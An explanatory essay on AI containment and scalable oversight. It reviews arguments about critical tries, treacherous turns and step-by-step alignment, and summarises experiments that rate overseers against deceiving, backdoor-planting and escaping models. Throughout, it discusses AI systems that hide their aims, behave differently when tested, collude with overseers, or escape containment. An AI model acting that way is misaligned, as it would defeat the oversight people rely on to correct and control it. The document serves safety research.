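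Coordination between AI models matters for containment because the overseer may be another AI model. Carlsmith thinks people might need a second superintelligent system to supervise a superintelligent assistant whose behaviour they can't understand. Containment that neither system could break alone might then fail if the two worked together, and testing them separately would not reveal this weakness. He thinks people might prevent such cooperation by denying the systems private channels of communication, at least while they are only somewhat superhuman.

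The argument is much weaker when failures are uncoordinated. If one system breaks out in March and another in September, people have six months to deal with the first and learn from it. Uncoordinated failures rule out a second chance only if they come close together, for example because a war gives many systems an opening at once. So the argument is strongest where one system, or a group able to cooperate, could win in a single attempt.

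There may also be more than one critical try. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects several, because each generation of AI systems will help to build the next. In a comment on *Irretrievability*, he guesses that people would have about a two-thirds chance of getting through one such try if nothing else made it harder. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of getting through both would be 4/9, or about 44%, and people who got through the first would still have a one-in-three chance of failing the second.

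### Whether the difference is a relevant one

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepted that a situation in which mistakes are fatal differs from one in which they aren't, but said the two might be alike in the respects that matter. He gave the example of a machine from an American factory, which usually works in Australia too. To support premise 4, somebody has to show that the move from Before to After is riskier than the move to Australia, and Shlegeris did not think such an abstract argument could show that.

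In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one of his defenders replied that a single relevant difference would probably be fatal. The strength of this argument depends on how many differences there are and how likely each is to break the safeguard. If a system's real situation differs from its tests in ten ways, and each difference has an independent 1% chance of breaking the safeguard, the safeguard survives about 90% of the time. At 5% each, it survives about 60% of the time, and at 20%, about 11%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and much of the disagreement comes from people's different guesses about them.

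Kokotajlo makes a stronger case by naming particular differences. Developers usually change several things at once between one model and the next. A system that runs a company's research for months will meet ideas and arguments that were absent from a short test, and it may change its mind. Most importantly, an AI system can try to work out whether it is in a test. Engineers can test a space capsule with a dummy instead of an astronaut because the capsule doesn't respond to the difference. If it worked properly only when it detected a dummy, the test would not show whether an astronaut would be safe.

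That last difference has no counterpart in the Australian example, since an ordinary machine does not adjust its behaviour to the country it is in. But the difference matters only if the system has aims that a takeover would serve. So, as Carlsmith says, how worrying a critical try is depends on how hard it is to give AI systems safe motives.

When researchers order a system to do its best to escape in a containment test, they supply the motive, so a stronger system would differ mostly in ability. The question is whether it would find escape routes that the weaker one missed. Yudkowsky thinks it would, and that boxing can work only on relatively weak systems because the human operators are not secure.

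Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, accepts that there will be critical tries but thinks that work on weaker systems can substantially change the odds of surviving them. *Irretrievability* did not change his mind, because Yudkowsky shows there that preparation can fall short, but not how far short it will fall in this case. This seems fair, since the historical examples support caution about premise 4 but are not enough to estimate its probability.

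### Whether any data could refute it

Danaher raised an early form of this worry by comparing Bostrom with sceptical theists, who answer the problem of evil by saying that God may have reasons beyond human understanding. They argue that we can't conclude that suffering is probably pointless just because it seems pointless. Bostrom similarly argues that we can't conclude that an AI system is probably safe just because it seems safe in a box.

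Danaher saw two possible responses. One is to treat the treacherous turn as absurd, a local version of Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. If good behaviour is no evidence of safety, then perhaps Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson was already waiting to turn on people. The other is to accept the idea and worry even more than Bostrom, to the point of shutting down AI research. Danaher did not settle on either, though he thought one difference from theism favoured the second.

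The comparison with Hume is weaker than it looks, because a planning system with bad aims would have a reason to behave well during tests, while the sunrise does not depend on whether anyone is watching. Watson was unlikely to plan in this way, but current language models are more likely to, since they can sometimes recognise a test.

Barnett and colleagues, who work at the AI company Mechanize, make this objection more strongly. They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. Millions of people use AI every day, they say, and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. In their analogy, a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. They add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5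 because OpenAI released them, observed problems and fixed them.

S.K., a LessWrong user who annotated the essay point by point, replied that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. If that is right, both sides predict today's good behaviour, so it isn't evidence for one side over the other.

But Yudkowsky and Soares cannot use this reply to dismiss every reassuring result, because they also cite bad behaviour by current models, such as blackmail in test scenarios, as support for their theory. If finding bad behaviour supports the theory, not finding it must count against the theory, though perhaps only a little. Suppose tests had a 60% chance of turning up such behaviour if their theory is true, and a 20% chance if a rival theory is true. Finding it would then triple the odds of their theory against the rival, and not finding it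 would halve them.

Much of this dispute is about whether AI systems will have bad aims. The narrower claim, that success with weak systems is a poor guide to success with a superintelligence, is partly testable. Researchers can check whether safeguards developed on one generation of models hold for the next, and repeated success would make premise 4 less plausible. But they cannot test the final step into After without taking it. The claim that safeguards will keep working after that step is equally untestable in advance, so calling the pessimistic claim unfalsifiable gives no reason to prefer the optimistic one.

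Evidence about how systems think could be more useful than further evidence of good behaviour. Kokotajlo places much of his remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, because catching a hidden aim early could turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. But a system might adjust its thinking under surveillance, as Bostrom's does, so researchers would first have to show that their tools can find an aim it is trying to hide.

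## The view that evidence builds up step by step

Other researchers think containment experiments can teach people about a superintelligence, but only through many systems in between, each a little more capable than the last. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a reassessment of a well-known list of Yudkowsky's arguments, illustrates the idea with OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4 was harder to align than GPT-3, but the techniques used on GPT-3 didn't have to work on GPT-5.4. Developers only had to handle the change from roughly GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then to GPT-5.5.

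Most defenders of this view write about alignment, but much of their reasoning applies to containers as well.

### Trouble that shows before it is fatal

In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Boaz Barak mainly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares think in binary terms about something continuous. AI capabilities have grown exponentially, but without a sharp break. They have also grown unevenly, so a model can pass human experts at one skill while it trails them at another, and Barak therefore expects no single moment when AI becomes superhuman. By his reading of measurements from the evaluator METR, the length of the tasks that models can complete has roughly quadrupled each year. At that rate, noticeable time should pass between a model that matches a top hacker of 2025 and one that matches a top team, and again before a model matches the strongest nation states at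 hacking, and defenders would have AI to help them throughout.

To be dangerous, a system also needs certain tendencies, such as acting covertly for its own goals and resisting attempts to change those goals. Barak thinks these tendencies change continuously too. They may grow or shrink from one model to the next, but if they grow, he expects people to see the results well before any model can kill everyone. He thinks a treacherous turn is very unlikely to surprise people, because one generation of models would have to become secretive, care only about taking over the world, identify with its successors, and lie in wait until one of them was strong enough to do it.

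He also reworks the story of Bob, the mock dictator. In practice there would be many generations of Bobs, starting as interns and rising to manage teams of other Bobs. Later ones might run a real town and then a province. All of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Many copies of each Bob would work at once, so even if every copy calculated carefully whether to try to escape, some would get caught.

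The last point is weaker if the copies think alike, because a thousand copies that all decide to wait will produce no more escape attempts than one that does. The point is stronger for a system whose behaviour varies from run to run, as current language models' behaviour does.

Barak predicts that smaller escapes, each worse than the last, would give warning before a catastrophic one. He thinks people might see these failures, explain them away and still end in disaster, in which case they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

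Kokotajlo, commenting on the essay, agreed that progress will be fairly continuous but expects it to be fast. He does not expect to see a system scheme against its developer, take over a data centre, and then get caught and shut down. If he expected several such incidents before the first system that could succeed, he would agree that people would have multiple chances to learn. He asked Barak for examples of earlier failures that would resemble the first unrecoverable one closely enough to help prevent it. Barak, who was short of time, replied that several companies would release models in quick succession, each not dramatically different from the one before. His reply gives a reason to expect small steps but not the examples Kokotajlo asked for.

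### Learning from failures that people survive

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that researchers can learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures before the first critical try, for example by building small models that show a particular failure. He accepts that people must get alignment right on that first critical try. But he says Eliezer Yudkowsky often moves from this to a different claim, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures.

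He counts deception among the problems researchers can study in advance. In his view, they need to solve it first, because otherwise they won't notice the other problems and people will die. Solving it would let them study those other problems, so on this account deception is no reason to give up on experiments.

Christiano also doubts that a system could hide its abilities for long. Developers constantly train models to do impressive things, and training selects against any model that holds back. So before a system can do something extraordinary, people should have seen one do something slightly less extraordinary. This argument applies only to abilities that developers reward. It gives good reason to expect warning of a model that is very good at finding security flaws, because developers want and measure that skill, but weaker reason to expect warning of one that could persuade a guard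 to let it out.

Sam Marks had privately written his own list of disagreements with Yudkowsky, and much of it matched Christiano's. Marks also thought AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to try again.

Christiano and Marks disagreed about whether commercial pressure would make companies solve alignment. Christiano thought companies could probably build valuable products without solving it, so nothing would force them to solve it until it was too late. Marks thought many products might depend on solving parts of it, since nobody can sell a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. Containment looks closer to Christiano's case, because customers have no reason to complain about a model that could escape but hasn't, as they would about one that deletes their files.

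Christiano has faith in experiments, but he also thinks time could be short. He thinks a takeover could look like an abrupt coup, and that AI could go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition within years, or possibly months. According to a comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, he now gives only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, meaning that the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A faster takeoff would leave less time for trial and error.

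### No single large leap

At some point people will no longer be able to check the work of the systems they are testing. Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) that AI systems could then do the checking. Each generation would build and supervise a slightly more capable one, so no system would have to supervise one vastly smarter than itself.

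He begins with AI agents that can do research projects that would take a human expert 12 months, while people can still check whether the agents followed instructions. Developers ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month projects. That system then builds one that people can trust outside research, in fields such as diplomacy. This works only if building a trustworthy 24-month system is itself a project that would take a human expert 12 months.

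It isn't obvious how the weaker agents could check the stronger one, but Clymer suggests two ways. Many 12-month agents could work together to grade one 24-month agent. Or the weaker agents could collect difficult forecasting questions from historical records, withhold the outcomes, and use them to grade the stronger agent's forecasts. A container can give its overseer similar advantages, because the overseer knows where the tripwires are and can rerun a test from the beginning.

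Clymer expected readers to object that he had just hidden one huge change by cutting it into small pieces. He answers that the labour spent on oversight grows with capability. More capable systems do work that is harder for humans to evaluate, but they also do more of the evaluating.

The first agents also don't need perfect motives. Clymer describes a "god emperor test", which a system passes if it would keep democratic institutions in power even when it could do whatever it liked. He thinks most humans would fail. The 12-month agents only have to follow instructions on research projects much like the ones they trained on. Containment fits this plan because it can keep a partly trustworthy system in the kind of situation where it earned that trust.

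Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their book that an AI able to solve alignment would have to surpass human geniuses and would therefore be too dangerous to use. Clymer thinks a large number of one-year research agents might be able to solve it instead, and asks why a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over. He considers an AI takeover plausible but objects to treating it as nearly certain.

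### The argument as an induction

Together these arguments resemble a proof by induction. Mathematicians use this method to show that something is true of every whole number. They prove it for the first number, then prove that if it is true of any number it is also true of the next. Here the numbers are generations of AI systems, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and the aim is to show that people can safely use every generation, up to and including a superintelligence. Three conditions would be enough:

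1. People can trust the first system, M₁, to help oversee its successor.
2. Each step from Mₙ to Mₙ₊₁ is small enough that the checks that worked on Mₙ still work on Mₙ₊₁.
3. The overseer improves at each step at least as much as the system it oversees, so the capability gap doesn't widen.

Containment experiments mostly provide evidence about the second condition. A clean record for today's model supports one step, and most of the evidence about a superintelligence would come from experiments on systems that don't exist yet.

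The first condition fails if AI systems become untrustworthy before they become useful as overseers. A commenter on Clymer's essay accused him of assuming what he needed to prove, because Anthropic's model Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. Clymer admits that the first agents capable of 12-month research projects might scheme against their developers by default, but he thinks it could go either way. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubted in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023) that developers could hit the narrow range in which a system is strong enough to help but weak enough for people to align.

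The second condition can fail without anyone noticing, because training a model on human approval can hide the errors that people need to see for trial and error to work. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand trained this way learned to look as though it was holding a ball, because this was easier than holding it and the human graders couldn't tell the difference. John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that training on approval tends to have this effect even on weak models, since it favours whatever people systematically overlook.

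Reusing a safety test can have the same effect. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, they may only make it better at passing the test. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog defends trial and error but acknowledges this problem. It proposes about half a dozen separate safeguards, expecting that no model of the relevant ability could subvert all of them at once, and largely gives up on highly confident arguments for safety.

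One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming disagreed with him about what people will see if alignment fails. The co-author expects the observed rate of misbehaviour to fall to zero as models get better at recognising tests, and expects this to look like progress. So if the escape rate falls across model generations, containers could be improving or the tests could be getting worse, and researchers can't tell which from the rate alone.

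Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris at Redwood Research, described a case in which small steps would hardly help. In his example, every scheming system above some capability level X can reliably hide its intentions, and takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y. Researchers can then study only the schemers below X, which may be unrepresentative because they are bad at hiding, but the methods researchers develop have to work all the way up to Y. Even if there were fifty generations between X and Y, each a tiny improvement on the last, researchers would learn nothing about the systems' intentions by testing them. Barak replied that current and upcoming models can still provide useful insights, though one may be that the problem gets worse with scale.

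Greenblatt's case is probably the most serious problem for the step-by-step argument, because it does not require a sudden jump at any step. It is less of a problem for experiments in which researchers order a system to escape, provided the system really tries.

A new way of building AI could also make one of the steps large. Barak replies that if superintelligence needs a completely different approach, it is probably further away than people think. A commenter pointed out that the current approach and a new one might both lead to superintelligence, so somebody could discover a much faster method while developers are making small improvements to current models.

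For the third condition, Clymer's point about labour concerns the amount of oversight more than its honesty. If Mₙ has a hidden flaw, a million hours of its labour may pass the flaw on to Mₙ₊₁. Mowshowitz compares a chain in which A aligns B, B aligns C and C aligns D to a game of telephone, where each player repeats the previous player's mistakes and adds new ones.

Christiano's comparison with animal breeding suggests how far he expects the process to go. He thinks that a programme to breed humans for friendliness, always run carefully by the smartest of the friendly humans, could still break down, but perhaps only at a level very far beyond current human abilities.

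### The last step

No matter how small the steps are, one of them goes from Before to After, from a system that could not defeat humanity if it escaped to one that could. A commenter on Barak's essay compared the situation to a repeated game that people can lose only once.

*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* questions whether steady progress will reach the goal. Its example is a NASA that has not discovered metalworking and builds its rockets from wood. The engineers report good progress because they used maple in 2020 and now use oak. Each rocket is better than the last, but no kind of wood will survive the fuel.

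Shlegeris replies that, as with the machine shipped to Australia, the objection holds only if the untested situation differs in a relevant way. He thinks it might not, because he sees no strong reason why AI systems should start wanting to take over at about the same time as they become able to. If the desire comes much earlier, researchers can study hostile systems that are still weak. If it comes much later, people will have very capable and willing assistants before any system wants to take over.

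Greenblatt's case adds a third threshold, the ability to hide the wish to take over. If systems develop that wish early, researchers can study it only until the systems learn to hide it, which could happen long before they are able to take over.

The last step may change less for containment than for alignment. How well a lock holds a prisoner depends on his skill at picking locks, not on what he could do once free. Similarly, if researchers had made each generation try its hardest to escape and the container had held with room to spare, the final system's ability to take over the world would raise the stakes without weakening the container. This holds only if the earlier systems really tried and the final one is not much better at escaping than the one before it.

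### Making the steps shorter

*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* accepts the main objection, that experiments on current models can't include a superintelligence, but argues that every other approach has the same limitation. Even theoretical work does, because theorists also learned what they know in a world without one. The essay proposes making each step in the dark as short as possible.

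Wentworth argued that people will probably survive in worlds where they can see problems and fix them, and that the worlds where AI kills everyone are mostly those where this process fails. The essay agrees, but objects to treating the kind of world we live in as a matter of luck, because people can act to make trial and error work better.

Some of its suggestions would make lessons more likely to carry over. It recommends that researchers build theories that predict what will happen when an AI system gains a particular ability, check them against past models, and establish a record of good predictions. It also recommends measuring the effects of AI continuously. A containment team could publish its forecast of the next model's escape rate before testing it. A run of accurate forecasts would support the second condition much better than a run of tests without escapes, because a forecast can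 be wrong even when no model escapes.

The other suggestions would narrow the gap between the models that the lessons come from and the models they are applied to. Developers should test only models slightly more powerful than the last one. Ideally, they would not train a new model until they could show that the current one is adequately aligned and explain why. Governments should ban any plan that could lead to a sudden takeoff, and everyone should go as slowly as possible. Since some failures are probably inevitable, society should prepare to limit the damage with better cybersecurity, pandemic defences, and weaker but trusted AI systems that guard the stronger ones.

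Taking smaller steps does not necessarily reduce the total risk, because more steps are needed. Two steps that each have a 1% chance of disaster are about as risky as one step with a 2% chance. Smaller steps help if halving a step cuts its risk by more than half, or if people can survive the failures and fix the cause before going on. Both seem plausible while tests still reveal problems. Neither would help much between Greenblatt's levels X and Y, where extra tests would miss the same thing as the earlier ones.

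A rule about waiting also needs a standard for when to continue. Barak had asked what evidence from current AI would change his critics' minds, and one commenter's answer could serve as that standard. The commenter said that before developers advance the frontier, their models should almost never fail at safety-related tasks within their abilities, such as not deleting whole codebases and not lying in their written reasoning. Another commenter warned that researchers who aim for zero failures will mistake a lower failure rate for progress. That is a good reason to require an explanation as well as a low rate, as the essay on steps in the dark does.

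The essay describes competition as the main obstacle. Companies and countries fear that others will overpower them if they wait, and people disagree about how great the danger is. The essay says that easing the competition would do more good than any of the technical measures, but it offers no way to do this. It also says that great uncertainty would remain even with every measure in place, and that the only truly safe plan is not to build superintelligence. A developer that chooses to take smaller steps can't make its rivals do the same.

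## The view that it depends on the capability gap

Taking small steps helps only if overseers can keep up with each new system. Some researchers therefore try to measure how far an overseer can fall behind before oversight stops working. On this view, no one can say whether a container would hold without specifying the capability gap between the overseer and the system inside. Results from weak systems are valid for the gaps tested, and perhaps for slightly larger ones. Designers of safeguards for current models do not generally claim that those safeguards would contain a superintelligence.

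Engels and colleagues at MIT made the most direct attempt to measure the effect of the capability gap. In early 2025 they had language models play games in which one model tries to get away with something and another, often less capable, tries to stop it. They wanted to estimate a numerical chance of failure, as regulators do for nuclear reactors, where the chance of core damage must be less than 1 in 10,000 per year.

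### Ratings borrowed from chess

Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings gives each one's chance of winning. Engels and colleagues use the same formula for oversight. If *p* is the chance that the overseer wins, then

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((AI rating − overseer rating)/400))

At equal ratings the exponent is zero, so the overseer wins 50% of the time. If the AI is 200 points ahead, the overseer wins 24% of the time. This falls to 9% at 400 points and 1% at 800. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds against the overseer by ten. The formula is symmetrical, so an overseer who is 400 points ahead wins 91% of the time.

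These ratings apply to only one game. Each model gets one rating for playing the overseer and another for playing the AI that the overseer has to stop, because a model that is good at spotting lies may be bad at telling them. The researchers play every model against every other in both roles, then choose the ratings that best fit the wins and losses.

A third rating measures general ability. It comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. The capability gap is the difference between two models' general ratings, but the formula uses the difference between their ratings in the game. A capability gap of 400 therefore does not necessarily leave the overseer with a 9% chance. The overseer's chance depends on how much general ability helps each side in the game.

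### When a larger gap stops mattering

Engels and colleagues propose that as general ability increases, skill at a game is flat at first, then rises, then goes flat again. A toddler loses every game of chess, and so does a slightly cleverer toddler. Once players understand the game, more ability brings more skill. The researchers treat this part as a straight line. If its slope is 0.5, a model with 100 more points of general ability would score 50 points higher in the game. Eventually there may be nothing left to learn. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is far more intelligent.

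The researchers tested this idea on a game in which two players take turns counting to 21. Each says between one and four numbers per turn, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then stopping at 6, 11 and 16. If the opponent says two numbers, for instance, the first player says three. The researchers asked language models to write programs to play the game, then ran the programs against each other. The ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose in the middle, and levelled off among models that had found the winning strategy, though some of the weaker models did not fit this pattern.

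A person who knew the strategy and went first would beat a superintelligence at the counting game every time. If containment worked like this, a larger capability gap would make no difference once the overseer had learned to play perfectly. But the game is safe because the opponent can only say numbers, and the overseer of a real container rarely has a complete list of what the system inside can do. A system that can only pick from a few multiple-choice answers comes closer to the counting game.

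The contained system and its overseer may also level off at different points. If the system levels off first, the overseer can catch up, but if the overseer levels off first, the system can keep pulling away. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) gives a possible example of the second case. In its experiments, one model read another's written reasoning to detect cheating on maths problems. Larger monitors caught more cheating, but a monitor with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) did little better than one with 14 billion. Stronger cheating models were also harder to catch, because their reasoning looked better.

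### The four oversight games

Engels and colleagues went on to test up to fourteen models in four games that resemble real oversight more closely.

In Mafia, five players are villagers and one is secretly the Mafia. Each night the Mafia eliminates a villager, and each day the surviving players talk and vote somebody out. The villagers represent the overseer. Both sides got better as general ability increased, but the villagers improved faster at detecting deception than the Mafia did at deceiving. The researchers tried only this mix of players and warn that other mixes might give a different trend.

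In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge, the overseer, decides between them. More capable models were better judges, but debaters' ratings stayed flat as capability rose, which the researchers expected because the two debaters work against each other. This pattern held on three of the four question sets, while on the fourth neither judges nor debaters improved much. The game assumes that the debaters are opponents, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

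In Backdoor Code, one model plants a hidden fault in a working program, and another reviews the program and judges whether it looks malicious. The game favours the reviewer, and even the strongest models barely exceeded a 50% success rate when they tried to fool the weakest reviewers. But the hider's performance improved more with general ability than the reviewer's did. Taken alone, this trend is worrying, because the hider would eventually pull ahead if it continued in a straight line.

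The researchers found that more capable models were more likely to produce an altered program that met the task's basic requirements. Among programs that met them, reviewers were no more likely to miss the fault if a more capable model had written it. So the hiders' improvement mostly reflects programming ability rather than skill at deception, and it might level off once models almost always produce a program that works. The planted faults were also simpler than real ones and would often have been obvious to a human.

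The fourth game, Wargames, is the role-played escape from a fictional AI company. Each pair of models played it 50 times. More capable models were better monitors, but the escaping side's rating hardly changed with capability. The researchers adjusted the rules to see whether more capable models would then escape more often, but this made little difference. They suggest that the models may have done equally well because they all tried similar plans. The choice of judge may also have affected the results, because Gemini 2.0 Flash, which narrated and judged the game, is unlikely to have credited plans it couldn't follow.

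The researchers used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 points more capable than its overseer. They assumed that the overseer could work through intermediate models, in whatever number of steps gives the best result.

| Game | Overseer's rating as ability rises | Other side's rating as ability rises | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
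| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the other side's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Nearly flat | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure, but a judge who tossed a coin would do almost as well. In the other games, a player choosing at random almost never wins, so even 10% reflects some skill.

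The capability gap can't explain all of these results, because whether oversight works also depends on the game. In Wargames, a more capable AI was hardly better at escaping, so the low estimate must come mostly from a monitor that was weak at the game. If extra capability didn't help the AI escape at all, the same monitor would do no better against a system of its own level. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for arrangements in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the system does.

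Even the figures for a gap of 400 are extrapolations. The weakest model tested had a general rating of 1,103 and the strongest 1,377, so no overseer in these games faced a system more than 274 points above it. To reach 400, the researchers extended the straight lines and assumed that neither side would level off.

### Acting, and measuring ability by votes

The researchers told these models to deceive, and none of the models had a reason of its own to do so. The researchers acknowledge that training models to behave adversarially would have been more realistic, but they couldn't do this with every model because the developers of many of them don't allow outsiders to retrain them in this way. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that the researchers left it out of that game. If other models agreed to play but didn't try their hardest, the escaping side's ratings would be too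 low, and so would any estimate of how quickly those ratings rise with ability.

The measure of general ability is also rough, as Engels and colleagues admit. Arena votes record which answers people like, and a model can become more likeable without becoming better at planning or deception, or the reverse. On 22 November 2026, the text rankings of Arena (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a rating of 1,502 and Claude Opus 4.6, which is several releases older, 1,503. By this measure there is no capability gap between them. Finding out whether one could guard the other would require comparing them on harder tasks than everyday chat.

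*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) uses a different, small version of Mafia to measure how well ten models deceive others, detect deception and pass on what they know. Smaller models repeatedly beat their developers' flagship models. This is consistent with the upward trend that Engels and colleagues found across their range of models, because a trend can be real even when many pairs of models go against it. But a developer choosing one model to oversee another needs to know which of those two would win, and their general ratings may be a poor guide.

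### Evidence from newer models

The strongest model in the four games was a version of ChatGPT-4o. By November 2026, Arena ranked the March 2025 version 101st out of 427 models. The new ratings are not strictly comparable with the old ones because, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began counting votes from another kind of comparison and correcting for two biases in them in May 2026. Even so, other models have clearly superseded the ones in the study.

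Nobody seems to have repeated all four games with newer models. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reviews research on how safety changes as models grow and still counts the 2025 study among the closest existing measurements. Several later experiments test parts of the same question, mostly using debate.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological topics in front of less capable judges. Some judges were people without expertise in the topic, balanced so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about it. The proportion of these people who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterward. People who instead questioned a single model arguing for one answer did not improve.

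Weaker AI judges gave mixed results. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 47.5%, about what guessing would give. Carro and colleagues consider the capability gap largest for the humans and the small open models, yet debate helped the humans and did not significantly help any of the small models. So we can't predict whether a method will help an overseer just from knowing that the overseer is far behind. The kind of overseer also matters, which is a problem for experiments that use a weak model in place of a person.

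A wide gap can even be useful when the more capable model is helping the overseer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave judges proposed answers to programming and logic problems. One strong model defended its answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. One of those three pairings had the widest gap in the study, with the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, able to solve 12.5% of the logic puzzles unaided and the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5%.

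According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. The judge's ability to solve the problems did not predict where debate would help. They treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. The critics were also free to say what they thought was true, so the experiment shows how a judge can benefit from a more capable assistant that is trying to help, but not how it would cope with one trying to mislead it.

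The best method may also depend on the capability gap. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models try to settle their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. For one pair of models, this raised the weakest judge's results by 6.3% compared with debate, but lowered the results of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The proposed explanation is that strong judges can learn from complicated arguments that confuse weak ones. A team that tested both methods only with strong judges would have chosen debate, and might then have used it with weak judges, where it works worse.

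### Chained oversight

If one overseer can't manage a large capability gap, a chain of them might. In Clymer's version, a trusted model oversees a slightly more capable one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this approach nested scalable oversight and work out when it should succeed.

The chain succeeds only if every step does. If the steps are independent, the chain's chance of success is the product of the steps' chances, so five steps that each succeed 90% of the time give 0.9⁵, or 59%, and twenty give 12%. For a five-step chain to reach 90%, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

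Adding steps therefore has a cost, but it also makes each step easier, because the overseer faces a smaller gap. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point in the game for both sides, and that the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over a system of equal ability. People want to oversee a system that is 800 points more capable than their first trusted model. The formula gives the following results:

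| Number of steps | Capability gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 80 | 86% | 23% |

Four steps are best here, because using ten makes each step only a little safer and adds six chances to fail.

Without the overseer's 400-point advantage, a single step across the gap of 800 succeeds 1% of the time, two steps 0.8%, and four steps 0.3%. Overseeing the final system directly is then the best choice, though it almost always fails. When two sides of equal ability are evenly matched, even a tiny step succeeds at most half the time, and a longer chain adds more steps that must each succeed. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best in this case, and also when the game becomes extremely hard for the overseer. When the overseer's advantage is overwhelming, the best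 number of steps approaches the capability gap divided by about 174, which is about nine steps for a gap of 1,500.

In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, the best number of steps grew with the capability gap, because greater capability helped the overseer more than the other side. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for medium gaps and one step for larger ones. The reviewer in that game starts with an advantage but loses it as both sides become more capable, so the later steps of a long chain would be the most dangerous.

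This puts a condition on Clymer's argument. A chain of small steps can extend oversight to much more capable systems only if an overseer usually beats a system as capable as itself. Otherwise, making the steps smaller won't help.

The calculation also assumes that when an overseer wins, the system it was watching becomes trustworthy enough to oversee the next one. But catching a planted fault stops only that fault and doesn't make the model that planted it more trustworthy. To build a chain of overseers, developers would have to turn each system they catch misbehaving into one that no longer tries to, and the four games don't measure how often they could do that.

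It is also doubtful that the steps succeed or fail independently. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. An overseer that makes the same mistakes as the system it checks will tend to overlook them, which lowers the chance of success at each step. Correlation between steps, however, can raise the chance that the whole chain succeeds. Five steps that each have a 90% chance of success would all succeed 59% of the time if they were independent, but 90% of the time if they always failed together. Engels and colleagues accept that links between steps could make errors worse or better, and they tested only single steps.

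A chain that succeeds once may have to succeed again, since developers will keep building new systems. Suppose any failure would mean losing control permanently. If each attempt has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of still being in control halves about every seven attempts. If each has a 1% chance, it halves about every 69. Engels and colleagues call this halving time the "control half life". Developers could lengthen it by making each attempt safer or by making attempts less often.

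### Extending the line

In a summary of the work for a general audience, Engels and colleagues write that success in their games falls to about zero once the gap exceeds roughly 1,000 points. In the paper, however, success at Debate levels off at about 50%, the same as guessing. If the lines are straight, these particular methods would probably fail to contain a superintelligence. But a gap of 1,000 points is almost four times as wide as any in the experiments, and small errors grow as the lines are extended.

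Suppose researchers estimate that the contained system gains one game point for each point of general ability, a slope of 1, and calculate that the overseer has a 50% chance of winning at a gap of 2,000 points. If the true slope is 1.1, the error of 0.1 becomes 200 rating points over that gap, and the overseer's chance is only 24%. If the true slope is 0.9, the chance is 76%. Data that fit both slopes would therefore not show whether the overseer would usually win or lose.

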